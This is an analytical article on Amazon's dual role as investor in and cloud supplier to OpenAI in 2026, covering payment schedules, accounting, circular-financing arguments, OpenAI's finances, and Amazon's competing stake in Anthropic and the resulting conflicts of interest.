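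In February 2026, a week before the Amazon deal, CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, less than it had previously planned. If OpenAI spreads each AWS contract evenly over its term, it will have paid AWS about $88 billion by the end of 2030, or 15% of the $600 billion. The share will be smaller if most of the Trainium spending comes in the 2030s, which the slow start in 2027 makes more likely.

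## Amazon as OpenAI's investor and supplier at once

OpenAI has agreed to spend up to $138 billion with AWS, and Amazon has paid OpenAI $50 billion for shares. Amazon paid over about four months, while OpenAI's payments could continue until 2033 or later.

### The money in each direction

Neither company has published a year-by-year schedule, so the table below rests on assumptions:

- OpenAI spends the $38 billion from the November 2025 contract evenly from 2026 to 2032.
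- It spends the further $100 billion by the end of 2033.
- The $100 billion starts to flow in 2027, when Amazon expects OpenAI's use of Trainium to begin rising, and reaches its full annual level at the end of 2028.
- OpenAI spends exactly what it promised.

| Year | Amazon pays OpenAI | OpenAI pays AWS | OpenAI's payments so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 billion | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
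| 2027 | – | $9.6 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 2028 | – | $17.9 billion | $33.0 billion |
| 2029 | – | $22.1 billion | $55.0 billion |
| 2030 | – | $22.1 billion | $77.1 billion |
| 2031 | – | $22.1 billion | $99.2 billion |
| 2032 | – | $22.1 billion | $121.3 billion |
| 2033 | – | $16.7 billion | $138.0 billion |

OpenAI's payments pass $50 billion during 2029. If it spent both sums evenly from the start of 2026, its payments would pass $50 billion in October 2028.

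Amazon would not have earned its money back by then, because much of what OpenAI pays will cover the cost of chips, buildings and electricity. AWS kept 38.7% of its sales as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, $138 billion of sales would produce about $53 billion of operating profit over the eight years, slightly more than Amazon invested. Large contracts for AI chips probably earn a lower margin than AWS's average, but Amazon also keeps its OpenAI shares.

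### How Amazon records each flow

The example below uses invented sums to show what happens in Amazon's accounts.

| Step | Amazon's cash | What Amazon records | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys OpenAI shares | −$10 billion | An asset of $10 billion | None |
| OpenAI agrees to rent $6 billion of computing over three years | No change | $6 billion of backlog (contracted future sales) | None |
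| Amazon builds the data centre | −$5 billion | An asset of $5 billion, which loses $1 billion of value a year | None |
| OpenAI uses $2 billion of computing and pays for it | +$2 billion | Backlog falls to $4 billion | $2 billion |

Amazon never records the $10 billion as revenue, because it has only exchanged cash for shares. If AWS spends another $0.3 billion on power and staff, it reports $2 billion of revenue and $0.7 billion of operating profit in the first year. In that year, Amazon pays out $13.3 billion more than it receives.

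Amazon's investment can still support the revenue AWS earns from OpenAI. If OpenAI had no other money, it could pay AWS the $2 billion only because Amazon had bought its shares. If OpenAI's customers already paid it enough to cover the bill, AWS would have made the sale without the investment. Amazon's accounts look the same in both cases, which is why outsiders argue about them.

A later fall in the value of the shares would not affect AWS's results either, because Amazon would record the loss outside operating income. AWS could report a profitable year on its contract with OpenAI even if Amazon lost far more on the shares. Amazon also records gains outside operating income. In its first-quarter report, it described raising the value of its stakes in private companies when it could observe a higher price, such as in a new funding round.

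American accounting rules limit a supplier's ability to inflate its revenue by overpaying for a customer's shares. The supplier must generally deduct the excess from the revenue it earns from that customer. SoftBank, which doesn't sell cloud computing to OpenAI, invested in the same round at the same valuation, and that is some evidence that Amazon paid a fair price.

### Amazon's results to September 2026

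AWS's growth has accelerated all year, and Amazon's spending has grown faster still.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS sales | $37.6 billion | $42.2 billion | $46.0 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 28% | 37% | 39% |
| AWS operating income | $14.2 billion | $16.6 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Amazon's capital spending | $43.2 billion | $53.1 billion | $75.9 billion |
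| Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months | $1.2 billion | −$7.6 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Amazon's investment in OpenAI | $15.0 billion | $13.7 billion | $21.3 billion |

In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. AWS grew 20% in 2025, to $128.7 billion.

In July Amazon raised its 2026 capital spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, mainly because memory had become more expensive, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the earnings call. It spent $128 billion in 2025. Spending in the first three quarters of 2026 totaled $172 billion, which leaves $48 billion for the fourth. Amazon will exceed its plan unless fourth-quarter spending falls by more than a third from the third quarter's level. It expects to spend significantly more in 2027, 鲍 reported.

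Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for property and equipment. Amazon's definition excludes purchases of shares in other companies, so the $42.4 billion outflow does not include the OpenAI investment. Amazon paid the whole $50 billion within the same 12 months, so counting it would bring the outflow to $92.4 billion.

Amazon raised $67.0 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, most of it by the end of March, according to its second-quarter cash-flow statement. It put $28.7 billion into OpenAI during the same six months. Cash from every source goes into the same accounts, so the loans can't be matched to the OpenAI shares, but Amazon would have needed to borrow less if it hadn't bought the shares.

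Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published the third-quarter results, partly because investors were worried about its use of cash (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press). But Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over the 12 months, more than three times what it paid OpenAI.

### OpenAI's part in the backlog

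AWS's backlog was $496 billion at the end of June and $578 billion at the end of September. Amazon does not publish OpenAI's share of it. The two known contracts account for at most about $138 billion, or 24% of the September total, and the actual amount must be less because OpenAI has already used some of the computing. But Amazon also listed OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements since its July results. Amazon did not disclose the value of that agreement, and including it could make OpenAI's share higher.

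OpenAI's contracts account for a larger share of the backlog's growth than of its total size. Amazon told investors that the backlog had grown by a triple-digit percentage in a year, which means it at least doubled, growing by $289 billion or more. OpenAI signed both of its known contracts during that year. If the increase was $289 billion, they could account for up to 48% of it.

### The charge of circular financing

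In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends heavily with the supplier. In the AI industry, analysts first made this accusation against Nvidia. In 2025 Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities saw signs of a bubble in Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI. The same year, the short seller Jim Chanos compared Nvidia with Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, and complained that Nvidia was funding loss-making companies so that they could order its chips.

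Lucent had lent its customers money to buy its equipment, a practice called vendor financing. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, a young telecommunications company called Winstar. Lucent's sales looked strong while the loans lasted. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent lost the customer and much of the money it had lent.

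Applied to Amazon, the argument is that OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns, so it can keep its promises to suppliers only if investors keep paying. Amazon is both a supplier and one of the largest investors. Its $50 billion helps OpenAI sign contracts that no lender would back on the basis of OpenAI's profits. Those contracts add to AWS's backlog, which Amazon can cite when it borrows and builds. Amazon's willingness to invest at a high valuation also encourages others to do the same. Each step looks like evidence of demand even though Amazon supplied part of the money behind it.

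Amazon's position differs from Lucent's in three ways. AWS can record revenue only as OpenAI uses the computing, whereas Lucent could record a sale when it delivered the equipment. AWS also owns the chips and can rent them to another customer, whereas Lucent's customers kept the equipment when they failed. OpenAI does not have to repay the $50 billion, so a bad year cannot cause it to default on that money.

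Amazon is more exposed than Lucent was in two ways. A bankrupt company repays its lenders before its shareholders, so Amazon, as a shareholder, could recover less from OpenAI than Lucent, as a lender, could claim from Winstar. AWS must also pay for data centres years before OpenAI's rent covers their cost.

### Testing the replies

Supporters of such deals point first to the people and businesses that use AI. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times its level a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). That money comes from customers rather than from suppliers that invest in OpenAI, and it is much more than the $1.4 billion a quarter that OpenAI would pay AWS if it spread the $38 billion contract evenly.

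AWS's recent growth doesn't depend heavily on OpenAI either. AWS sold $13.0 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier. Excluding $1.4 billion for OpenAI, AWS still grew by 35%. If OpenAI actually paid twice as much, the rest of AWS grew by 31%. Some of the remaining growth comes from Anthropic, in which Amazon also holds shares, but Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI can explain only a small part of this year's sales.

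The same reply is weaker for the years ahead. Customer revenue covered less than half of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter, even excluding stock-based pay. Its contracts with AWS grow most in 2028 and 2029, when today's revenue would no longer be enough.

Money from other investors is a less convincing defence. Other investors promised more than half of the February round, but Nvidia, which sells the chips in many of the data centres OpenAI rents, promised $30 billion of that. Amazon and Nvidia together promised $80 billion, or 73% of the announced round. SoftBank's $30 billion is better evidence that investors without chips or cloud services to sell believe in OpenAI.

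In a more recent funding round, OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. OpenAI was still having trouble completing the round in early December. Investors are clearly willing to put in billions at a higher valuation than Amazon paid, but there are limits to the amount and valuation they will accept.

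The remaining reply is that AWS could rent OpenAI's capacity to other customers, which is true at the moment. Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed by April, when Trainium commitments from all customers exceeded $225 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In October, new capacity was still filling up almost immediately.

That works if OpenAI loses ground to a competitor that needs the same chips. It works much less well if demand for AI falls generally, because other customers would also cut back. There was a small sign of this risk on 4 December, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's growth had stalled. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12% that day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Nvidia's troubles at a Senate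 hearing were also unsettling AI shares, so OpenAI was not the only cause.

On these figures, the charge of circular financing is wrong about AWS's 2026 sales. It is more plausible for the backlog, because OpenAI's commitments may make up nearly a quarter of the total and it is uncertain whether OpenAI can meet them.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Reports of its 2025 loss vary widely because they measure different things:

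- OpenAI used up $8.5 billion of cash, as Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, noted from *Financial Times* reporting.
- It spent $34 billion, which is $21 billion more than its revenue.
- Its total loss was about $38.5 billion, according to audited documents seen by Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

The cash figure matters most for paying suppliers, since some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash.

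In 2026 both revenue and costs have grown quickly.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs, without stock-based pay | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

OpenAI is losing less on each dollar of revenue, but its total loss still grew because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. Stock-based pay added another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, bringing the operating loss to $13.5 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

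Growth has since stalled. Forlini reported that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own expectations. Annualized revenue projects revenue from a short period over a full year, and OpenAI would not say how it calculates the figure. The September figure had already confused investors. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, wrote that it was $20 billion lower than the one OpenAI had given them a month before. Blake attributed the gap to a difference in method.

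The stall does little harm to OpenAI's forecast of $35 billion in revenue for 2026. Revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, which leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth. A steady $50 billion a year brings in $12.5 billion a quarter. The 2027 forecast of $105 billion is harder to meet, because OpenAI would have to average more than twice its November rate all year.

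OpenAI held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). The company expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026, compared with a February estimate of $25 billion. At that pace, its reserve would last almost three years.

OpenAI will probably use up money faster after 2026. In July it projected that it would use up $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If that total still holds, $45 billion of it falls in 2026 and $233 billion in the next four years. If OpenAI uses a quarter of this year's $45 billion between October and December, it might begin 2027 with about $119 billion, leaving aside new investment. It would then run out around the end of 2028 and need to raise about $114 billion more by 2030. A stock market listing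 could provide roughly that much, since Anthropic's listing in November brought it $91.6 billion.

AWS is only one of OpenAI's suppliers. OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030. Over five years, that averages $150 billion a year, or three times its current annualized revenue. The plan in the July presentation was higher, at $856 billion, up from $600 billion in February. In the year-by-year illustration, AWS receives $77 billion by the end of 2030, about 9% of the July plan.

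OpenAI should have little trouble paying AWS in the near term. The illustrative bill for 2027 is $9.6 billion, or 19% of annualized revenue if revenue stays at $50 billion. The bill for 2029 is $22.1 billion, or 44% of the same revenue. At that revenue, OpenAI could not pay the 2029 bill and also meet its commitments to other suppliers, so the later payments depend on further growth, new investors or both.

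### What Amazon would lose if OpenAI cut its spending

Amazon's largest single exposure is its OpenAI shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation, a stake of 5% to 5.87% would be worth about $62 billion to $73 billion before OpenAI issues any new shares. If OpenAI's value instead fell to half of the $852 billion at which it closed the earlier round, Amazon's stake would be worth about $25 billion less than it paid. Losing the full $50 billion would cost Amazon 2.4 times its third-quarter net income, but its operations generate that much cash in less than four months.

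AWS's lost sales would depend on how much of the capacity OpenAI gave up could be rented to others. In the illustration, OpenAI pays $16.7 billion in 2029 under the February contract. If it gave up half of its 2 gigawatts and stopped paying for that half, AWS would have 1 gigawatt to rent to other customers.

| What other customers take | AWS's replacement sales | Sales lost in the year |
|---|---|---|
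| All of it, at the same price | $8.3 billion | None |
| All of it, at 30% less | $5.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Half of it, at 30% less | $2.9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| None of it | None | $8.3 billion |

Even the worst case is only 4.5% of AWS's current annualized sales, and AWS expects to be much larger by 2029. Profit would suffer more than sales, because AWS would already have bought the chips. On the middle estimate for Trainium3, a gigawatt costs AWS about $6.1 billion a year, and switching the chips off saves little except electricity. At a 30% discount, AWS would lose money on the capacity even if it rented all of it out.

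AWS would find it harder to attract new customers for Trainium than for Nvidia chips, because many would first have to adapt their software. AWS could use some of the capacity itself, for example to run models on Bedrock. It could also repurpose the buildings and power supplies more easily than the chips.

OpenAI may owe the money even if it does not use the computing, since the penalties for a cut are unknown. If OpenAI asked for relief, Amazon's interests as supplier and investor would conflict, but it would normally do better to insist on payment. Forgiving $1 billion would cost AWS $1 billion in sales and add at most about $50 million to $60 million to the value of Amazon's OpenAI shares. Forgiveness could make sense only if the bill threatened OpenAI's survival, because Amazon could then lose the whole value of its shares.

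The effect of a cut on AWS would also depend on when it came. AWS has yet to install most of the Trainium capacity it promised OpenAI, so if OpenAI reduced its order in early 2027, AWS could give the chips to customers already waiting or order fewer of them. By 2029, AWS would have paid for the full 2 gigawatts, and much of that equipment would be competing with newer chips.

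## Amazon's stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon had been investing in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, for more than two years before it bought any OpenAI shares. It has invested $18 billion in Anthropic and $50 billion in OpenAI. At Anthropic's listing price in November 2026, its Anthropic investment was worth about $289 billion, while its OpenAI shares were worth about $62 billion to $73 billion at the latest private valuation. Amazon therefore has more to gain from Anthropic's success than from OpenAI's. It also rents chips to both companies, sells their models and develops models of its own.

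### Amazon's investment in Anthropic since 2023

Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). In April 2026, two months after the OpenAI deal, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, as The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reported. That brought the possible total to $33 billion.

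| When | Amount | What Amazon receives |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to December 2025 | $8 billion | Convertible notes |
| April to June 2026 | $5 billion | Series G preferred stock, without votes |
| April to June 2026 | $5 billion | Series H preferred stock, without votes |
| Available until about May 2029 | Up to $15 billion | Common stock, now that Anthropic has listed |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* gives the split of the $18 billion Amazon had paid, citing the company's second-quarter report. The total in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026) suggests that Amazon had paid nothing further by the time of the listing.

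The remaining $15 billion for Anthropic has different terms from the $35 billion that Amazon owed OpenAI. OpenAI could force Amazon to pay by reaching a milestone or going public. Anthropic's money becomes available in stages as AWS delivers computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to take it. Late delivery therefore delays both the chips and the money. Outsiders can't tell how much money a given amount of capacity releases, because Anthropic redacted the units from the contract it filed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

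Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83. Amazon's preferred stock and some of its notes became 1.94 billion common shares, or 14.6% of the company according to the final prospectus. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had taken up their full option on 147 million extra shares. This reduced Amazon's stake to about 14.5%, worth $161 billion at $83 a share.

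Amazon still holds notes that can convert into another 1.55 billion Anthropic shares, worth $128 billion at that price. Converting them all would raise its stake to more than 23%, but a clause in the notes stops conversion once the stake reaches 12%. Amazon already owns more than 12% of the outstanding shares, so the contract must either count Anthropic's shares more broadly or leave out some of Amazon's. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that more of the notes convert at the end of each quarter as room opens under the cap. Anthropic repays in cash any notes that have not converted by maturity.

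### The two relationships compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed | $50 billion | Up to $33 billion |
| Money paid | $50 billion | $18 billion |
| Type of holding | Series C Preferred Stock | Class N common stock and convertible notes |
| Share of the company | About 5% as reported; 5.87% by calculation | About 14.5%, or more than 23% if all the notes convert |
| Votes and board rights | Undisclosed | No votes, except where the law requires them |
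| Trainium capacity | About 2 gigawatts, rising from 2027 | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| Spending with AWS | $138 billion under two contracts | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Product rights | Models on Bedrock; Managed Agents; exclusive third-party cloud distribution of Frontier | Models on Bedrock; Claude Managed Agents in preview |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's firm commitments to Trainium capacity are similar in size, although Anthropic has more room to grow. Anthropic may take up to five gigawatts, but its minimum payment wouldn't cover that much for ten years. OpenAI's contract implies a rough price of $6.25 billion per gigawatt-year. At that price, Anthropic's $110 billion would buy 17.6 gigawatt-years, an average of about 1.8 gigawatts over the decade, and OpenAI's $100 billion would buy 16 gigawatt-years.

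Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must pay its minimum whether or not it uses the computing capacity. OpenAI may have made the same promise, but its contract is private. Both contracts also contain obligations about how well AWS's chips perform, according to Amazon's first-quarter report. The report gives no details, but these obligations presumably give both developers some remedy if Trainium underperforms.

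Amazon's large stake in Anthropic gives it little formal power. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and another class of stock elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, a late draft of its prospectus. Amazon's shares gain votes only when Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

Amazon may have voting rights in OpenAI. Its first-quarter report describes its Anthropic stock as nonvoting but does not use that word for its OpenAI stock. Amazon owns only about 5% of OpenAI, though, so any voting rights would give it little power, and its commercial contracts probably give it more influence.

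### Why the two stakes look different in Amazon's accounts

Amazon uses two accounting methods for these holdings.

- **Convertible notes** count as debt. Amazon estimates their value every quarter and records any increase directly in shareholders' equity, so the gain does not count as profit.
- **Preferred stock in a private company** stays at its recorded value until a transaction reveals a new price, or until the investment loses value. Amazon records the change as non-operating income, so it does affect profit.

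Amazon accounts for its Series C stock in OpenAI under the method for preferred stock. Its stake in Anthropic combined both kinds of holding until the listing, so Amazon recorded the same rise in Anthropic's value in two ways.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 31 March 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic stock using the February funding round, which put the company at $380 billion. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. That valued the existing shares at $900 billion, 2.37 times the February figure.

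| | Preferred stock | Convertible notes |
|---|---|---|
| Value on 31 March | $32.0 billion | $42.2 billion |
| New money from Amazon | $10.0 billion | None |
| Increase in value | $50.5 billion | $55.7 billion |
| Value on 30 June | $92.5 billion | $97.9 billion |
| Does the increase count as profit? | Yes | No |

INDmoney, an investment site, gives the values for 30 June, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the $50.5 billion increase. The increase can be checked against the two funding rounds. Amazon had $32.0 billion of preferred stock and bought $5.0 billion more in Series G, for a total of $37.0 billion at the February price. Multiplying that by 2.37 gives $87.6 billion, an increase of $50.6 billion. Amazon bought its $5 billion of Series H stock at the new price, so that stock needed no adjustment.

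In its second-quarter results, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, about 95% of it from an increase in the value of its Anthropic preferred stock. Non-operating income was nearly twice Amazon's operating income of $27.5 billion and helped raise net income to $62.6 billion. Amazon sold no Anthropic shares to earn the gain, and its cash-flow statement subtracts it because it brought in no cash.

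In its last estimate before the listing, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, or $79.44 for each share they could convert into, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation. With no funding round that quarter, the preferred stock had hardly moved from its Series H value of about $56 a share, more than $23 below the notes. The higher estimate for the notes did not add to third-quarter profit, which fell slightly, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic, according to Amazon's results.

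Anthropic must also value these notes because it owes them, and its figure was lower, at $130.5 billion. It records any increase in their value as a loss. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including $72.4 billion from revaluing notes and similar instruments. Investors' growing confidence in Anthropic therefore produced a record gain for Amazon and most of Anthropic's reported loss, though neither amount involved cash.

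When Amazon converts notes into stock, it records their earlier gains as profit. It converted some in the first quarter and recorded a $4.5 billion gain from previous years. At the listing, it converted more notes into 293 million shares. At $83 a share, that conversion would add about $23 billion to fourth-quarter profit before tax. Revaluing the former preferred stock from about $56 to $83 would add another $44 billion. The total of $67 billion would exceed the second-quarter gain, but the share price at the end of December will affect the final amount.

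After that, Anthropic's share price will affect Amazon's profit every quarter. If the price falls by $10, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares will lose $19 billion in value, more than AWS's operating profit from July to September.

The recorded value of Amazon's OpenAI stake has changed much less than that of its Anthropic stake because Amazon bought all its OpenAI shares at one price. If OpenAI completes a funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, Amazon would probably revalue its stake at the new price and record a gain of roughly $12 billion to $23 billion. The range is wide because the size of Amazon's stake is uncertain.

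### Amazon's reasons for backing both

Amazon most often cites customer choice as its reason for backing both companies. On the third-quarter earnings call, Jassy predicted that six to eight comparable frontier models would exist within two or three years, and that most companies would use several, sometimes in the same application. Bedrock would be less attractive if it lacked models from one of the leading developers. In its April account of the Anthropic deal, Amazon said more than 100,000 organisations were using Claude models on Bedrock.

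But this is a reason to sell both companies' models, which AWS can do without owning shares in either. It also sells models from Google and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. At the end of March, all of Amazon's holdings of this kind in private companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI were worth about $1 billion.

Demand for Trainium better explains Amazon's stakes in both companies. Both times Amazon promised a developer tens of billions of dollars in 2026, the developer also committed to using Trainium on a large scale. Large developers help improve Trainium's software, and their orders give smaller customers some confidence in the chip. In its second-quarter results, Amazon cited both developers' "multi-gigawatt commitments" as evidence of Trainium's momentum. Having two large customers also keeps Trainium's future from depending on one company's technical choices.

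Owning both stakes also gives Amazon a hedge, but an uneven one. If customers move from Claude to ChatGPT, AWS can still rent chips to OpenAI and sell OpenAI's models. The shares protect Amazon less. If $100 billion of value passed from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would, counting the notes, lose about $23 billion on Anthropic and gain only $5 billion to $6 billion on OpenAI. Neither stake protects Amazon against a general fall in demand for AI.

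### Who gets the chips when they are scarce

AWS has promised more capacity than it can install quickly. If a Trainium3 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of other equipment, the 7 gigawatts that OpenAI and Anthropic could use would power about 4.7 million chips. At the pace Jassy described in October, AWS would need about two years to install that many, even if it installed only Trainium3 chips and used them all for these two companies.

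Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". OpenAI, in which Amazon has invested, fits that description. The warning shows that Anthropic does not regard its contract as complete protection. It is not evidence that AWS has delayed Anthropic's chips, because companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

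OpenAI has at least as much reason to worry that Amazon will favour its rival. Suppose AWS has one spare batch of chips, both developers would pay the same rent, and the batch would add $1 billion to the value of whichever company received it. Renting it to Anthropic would add about $230 million to the value of Amazon's holdings, while renting it to OpenAI would add $50 million to $59 million. Counting only its shares, Amazon would gain about four times as much by favouring Anthropic.

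Other considerations could outweigh that difference. Amazon would damage its cloud business if customers believed it allocated chips according to its investments. Breaking a delivery promise might also cost it money, since both contracts commit Amazon on chip performance and may also commit it on delivery. The risk of favoritism is greatest where the contracts leave AWS discretion, for example over which developer gets Trainium4 first.

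### What Amazon can learn about its rivals

A supplier on this scale learns some of its customers' plans. AWS has to know months in advance how much capacity a developer wants, where and when. A developer that reserves a large block for the spring may be planning a training run then and a new model in the summer. Engineers who help adapt a model to Trainium may also learn about the model's design. On Bedrock, AWS can see which models customers use and how quickly use of each is growing.

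This information would be useful to the teams that develop Amazon's Nova and Ergo models. Peter DeSantis leads those teams and Amazon's chip group. Having the same leader makes internal barriers more important, though it doesn't prove that information passes between the teams.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners could use what they learn about its operations to compete with it, and that they can see the prices and commercial terms it offers on their platforms. This exposure has grown as cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue has risen, from 11% in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their marketplaces and develop AI products that compete with it.

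AWS's data rules for Bedrock cover the text that customers send to models, so they don't solve this problem. Somebody at AWS has to see a developer's capacity orders and sales figures for the business to work. Confidentiality terms in the private contracts may restrict who sees them.

### Whether a shared investor softens competition

An investor with shares in two rivals can lose when one takes business from the other. Suppose a price cut by OpenAI would raise its value by $10 billion and lower Anthropic's by $12 billion. OpenAI's other shareholders would want the cut. Amazon would gain about $0.5 billion on its OpenAI shares but lose about $2.8 billion on Anthropic, so it would prefer both companies to keep their prices up.

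To act on that preference, Amazon would need a way to influence OpenAI's prices. Its small shareholding would hardly be enough, and at Anthropic it has no vote. The commercial contracts are a more plausible route, since AWS negotiates with both developers over how it sells their models. Amazon also benefits from lower prices, because cheap models attract customers to Bedrock and increase the use of its chips.

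The limited evidence on prices doesn't suggest weaker competition. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% around the time Amazon finished paying for its OpenAI shares. Amazon's stakes in both companies didn't prevent that cut, but one cut can't show what OpenAI would have charged without Amazon as a shareholder.

The companies have mainly answered such objections by saying that Amazon does not control Anthropic. During a British competition review in 2024, both said that Amazon had no seat on Anthropic's board and that Anthropic was free to work with other providers. Anthropic's later contracts support the second point. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, which is more than it has promised Amazon over a longer period, and at least $47.2 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If AWS treated it badly, Anthropic would have other suppliers, but it would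 still have to pay AWS.

The non-voting shares are the strongest documented safeguard because they are part of Anthropic's corporate structure. The 12% conversion cap is weaker, since Amazon's decision not to waive it for the listing implies that it could have. Neither measure directly addresses the chip queue or the flow of information, where Amazon has influence as a supplier.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and Google

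Several other suppliers to OpenAI and Anthropic are also shareholders. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock at the offer price in a private sale alongside its listing.

| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 5% to 5.87% | About 14.5%, plus convertible notes | Cloud computing and Trainium chips to both |
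| Microsoft | About 25% | $1 billion of stock bought at the listing, about 0.1% | Cloud computing to both |
| Nvidia | $30 billion promised in February | $10 billion of stock bought at the listing, about 0.9% | Chips that both use, mostly through cloud providers |
| Google | None announced | About 13.3% | Cloud computing and TPU chips to both |

Like Amazon, Microsoft holds stakes in both companies, but its larger one is in OpenAI. The Anthropic shares it bought at the listing are too few to be much of a hedge. If OpenAI lost $100 billion in value and Anthropic gained the same amount, Microsoft would lose about $25 billion and gain $90 million on those shares. Its other ties to Anthropic matter more, because it expects at least $47.2 billion in computing fees from Anthropic and sells Claude to its own customers.

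Google has the most direct conflict of interest with Anthropic. It owns nearly as much of the company as Amazon does, has a larger computing contract and sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Google's shares, like Amazon's, carry no vote. Google has paid about $33 billion for its stake, including $10 billion at the listing. Amazon has invested less and made a much larger profit, mostly because the conversion prices of its early notes were fixed when Anthropic was worth far less.

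Nvidia's position is different because it sells chips to nearly every large developer and cloud provider, so it gains when any of them buys more. Its two investments support customers that might otherwise rely more heavily on Trainium or TPUs. AMD and Broadcom, which have chip deals with OpenAI, also bought Anthropic stock at the listing. AMD bought $2.5 billion and Broadcom bought $1 billion.

Amazon is the only one of these companies known to own at least 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its conflict of interest is harder to avoid than Microsoft's or Google's because nearly any decision that favours one developer affects Amazon's large investment in the other.

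### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then chaired by Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers in January 2024. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In a report a year later, FTC staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing and engineers, make it harder for developers to change suppliers, and give cloud providers sensitive information that their competitors lack. The staff also noted that developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Lichtenberg reports that Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

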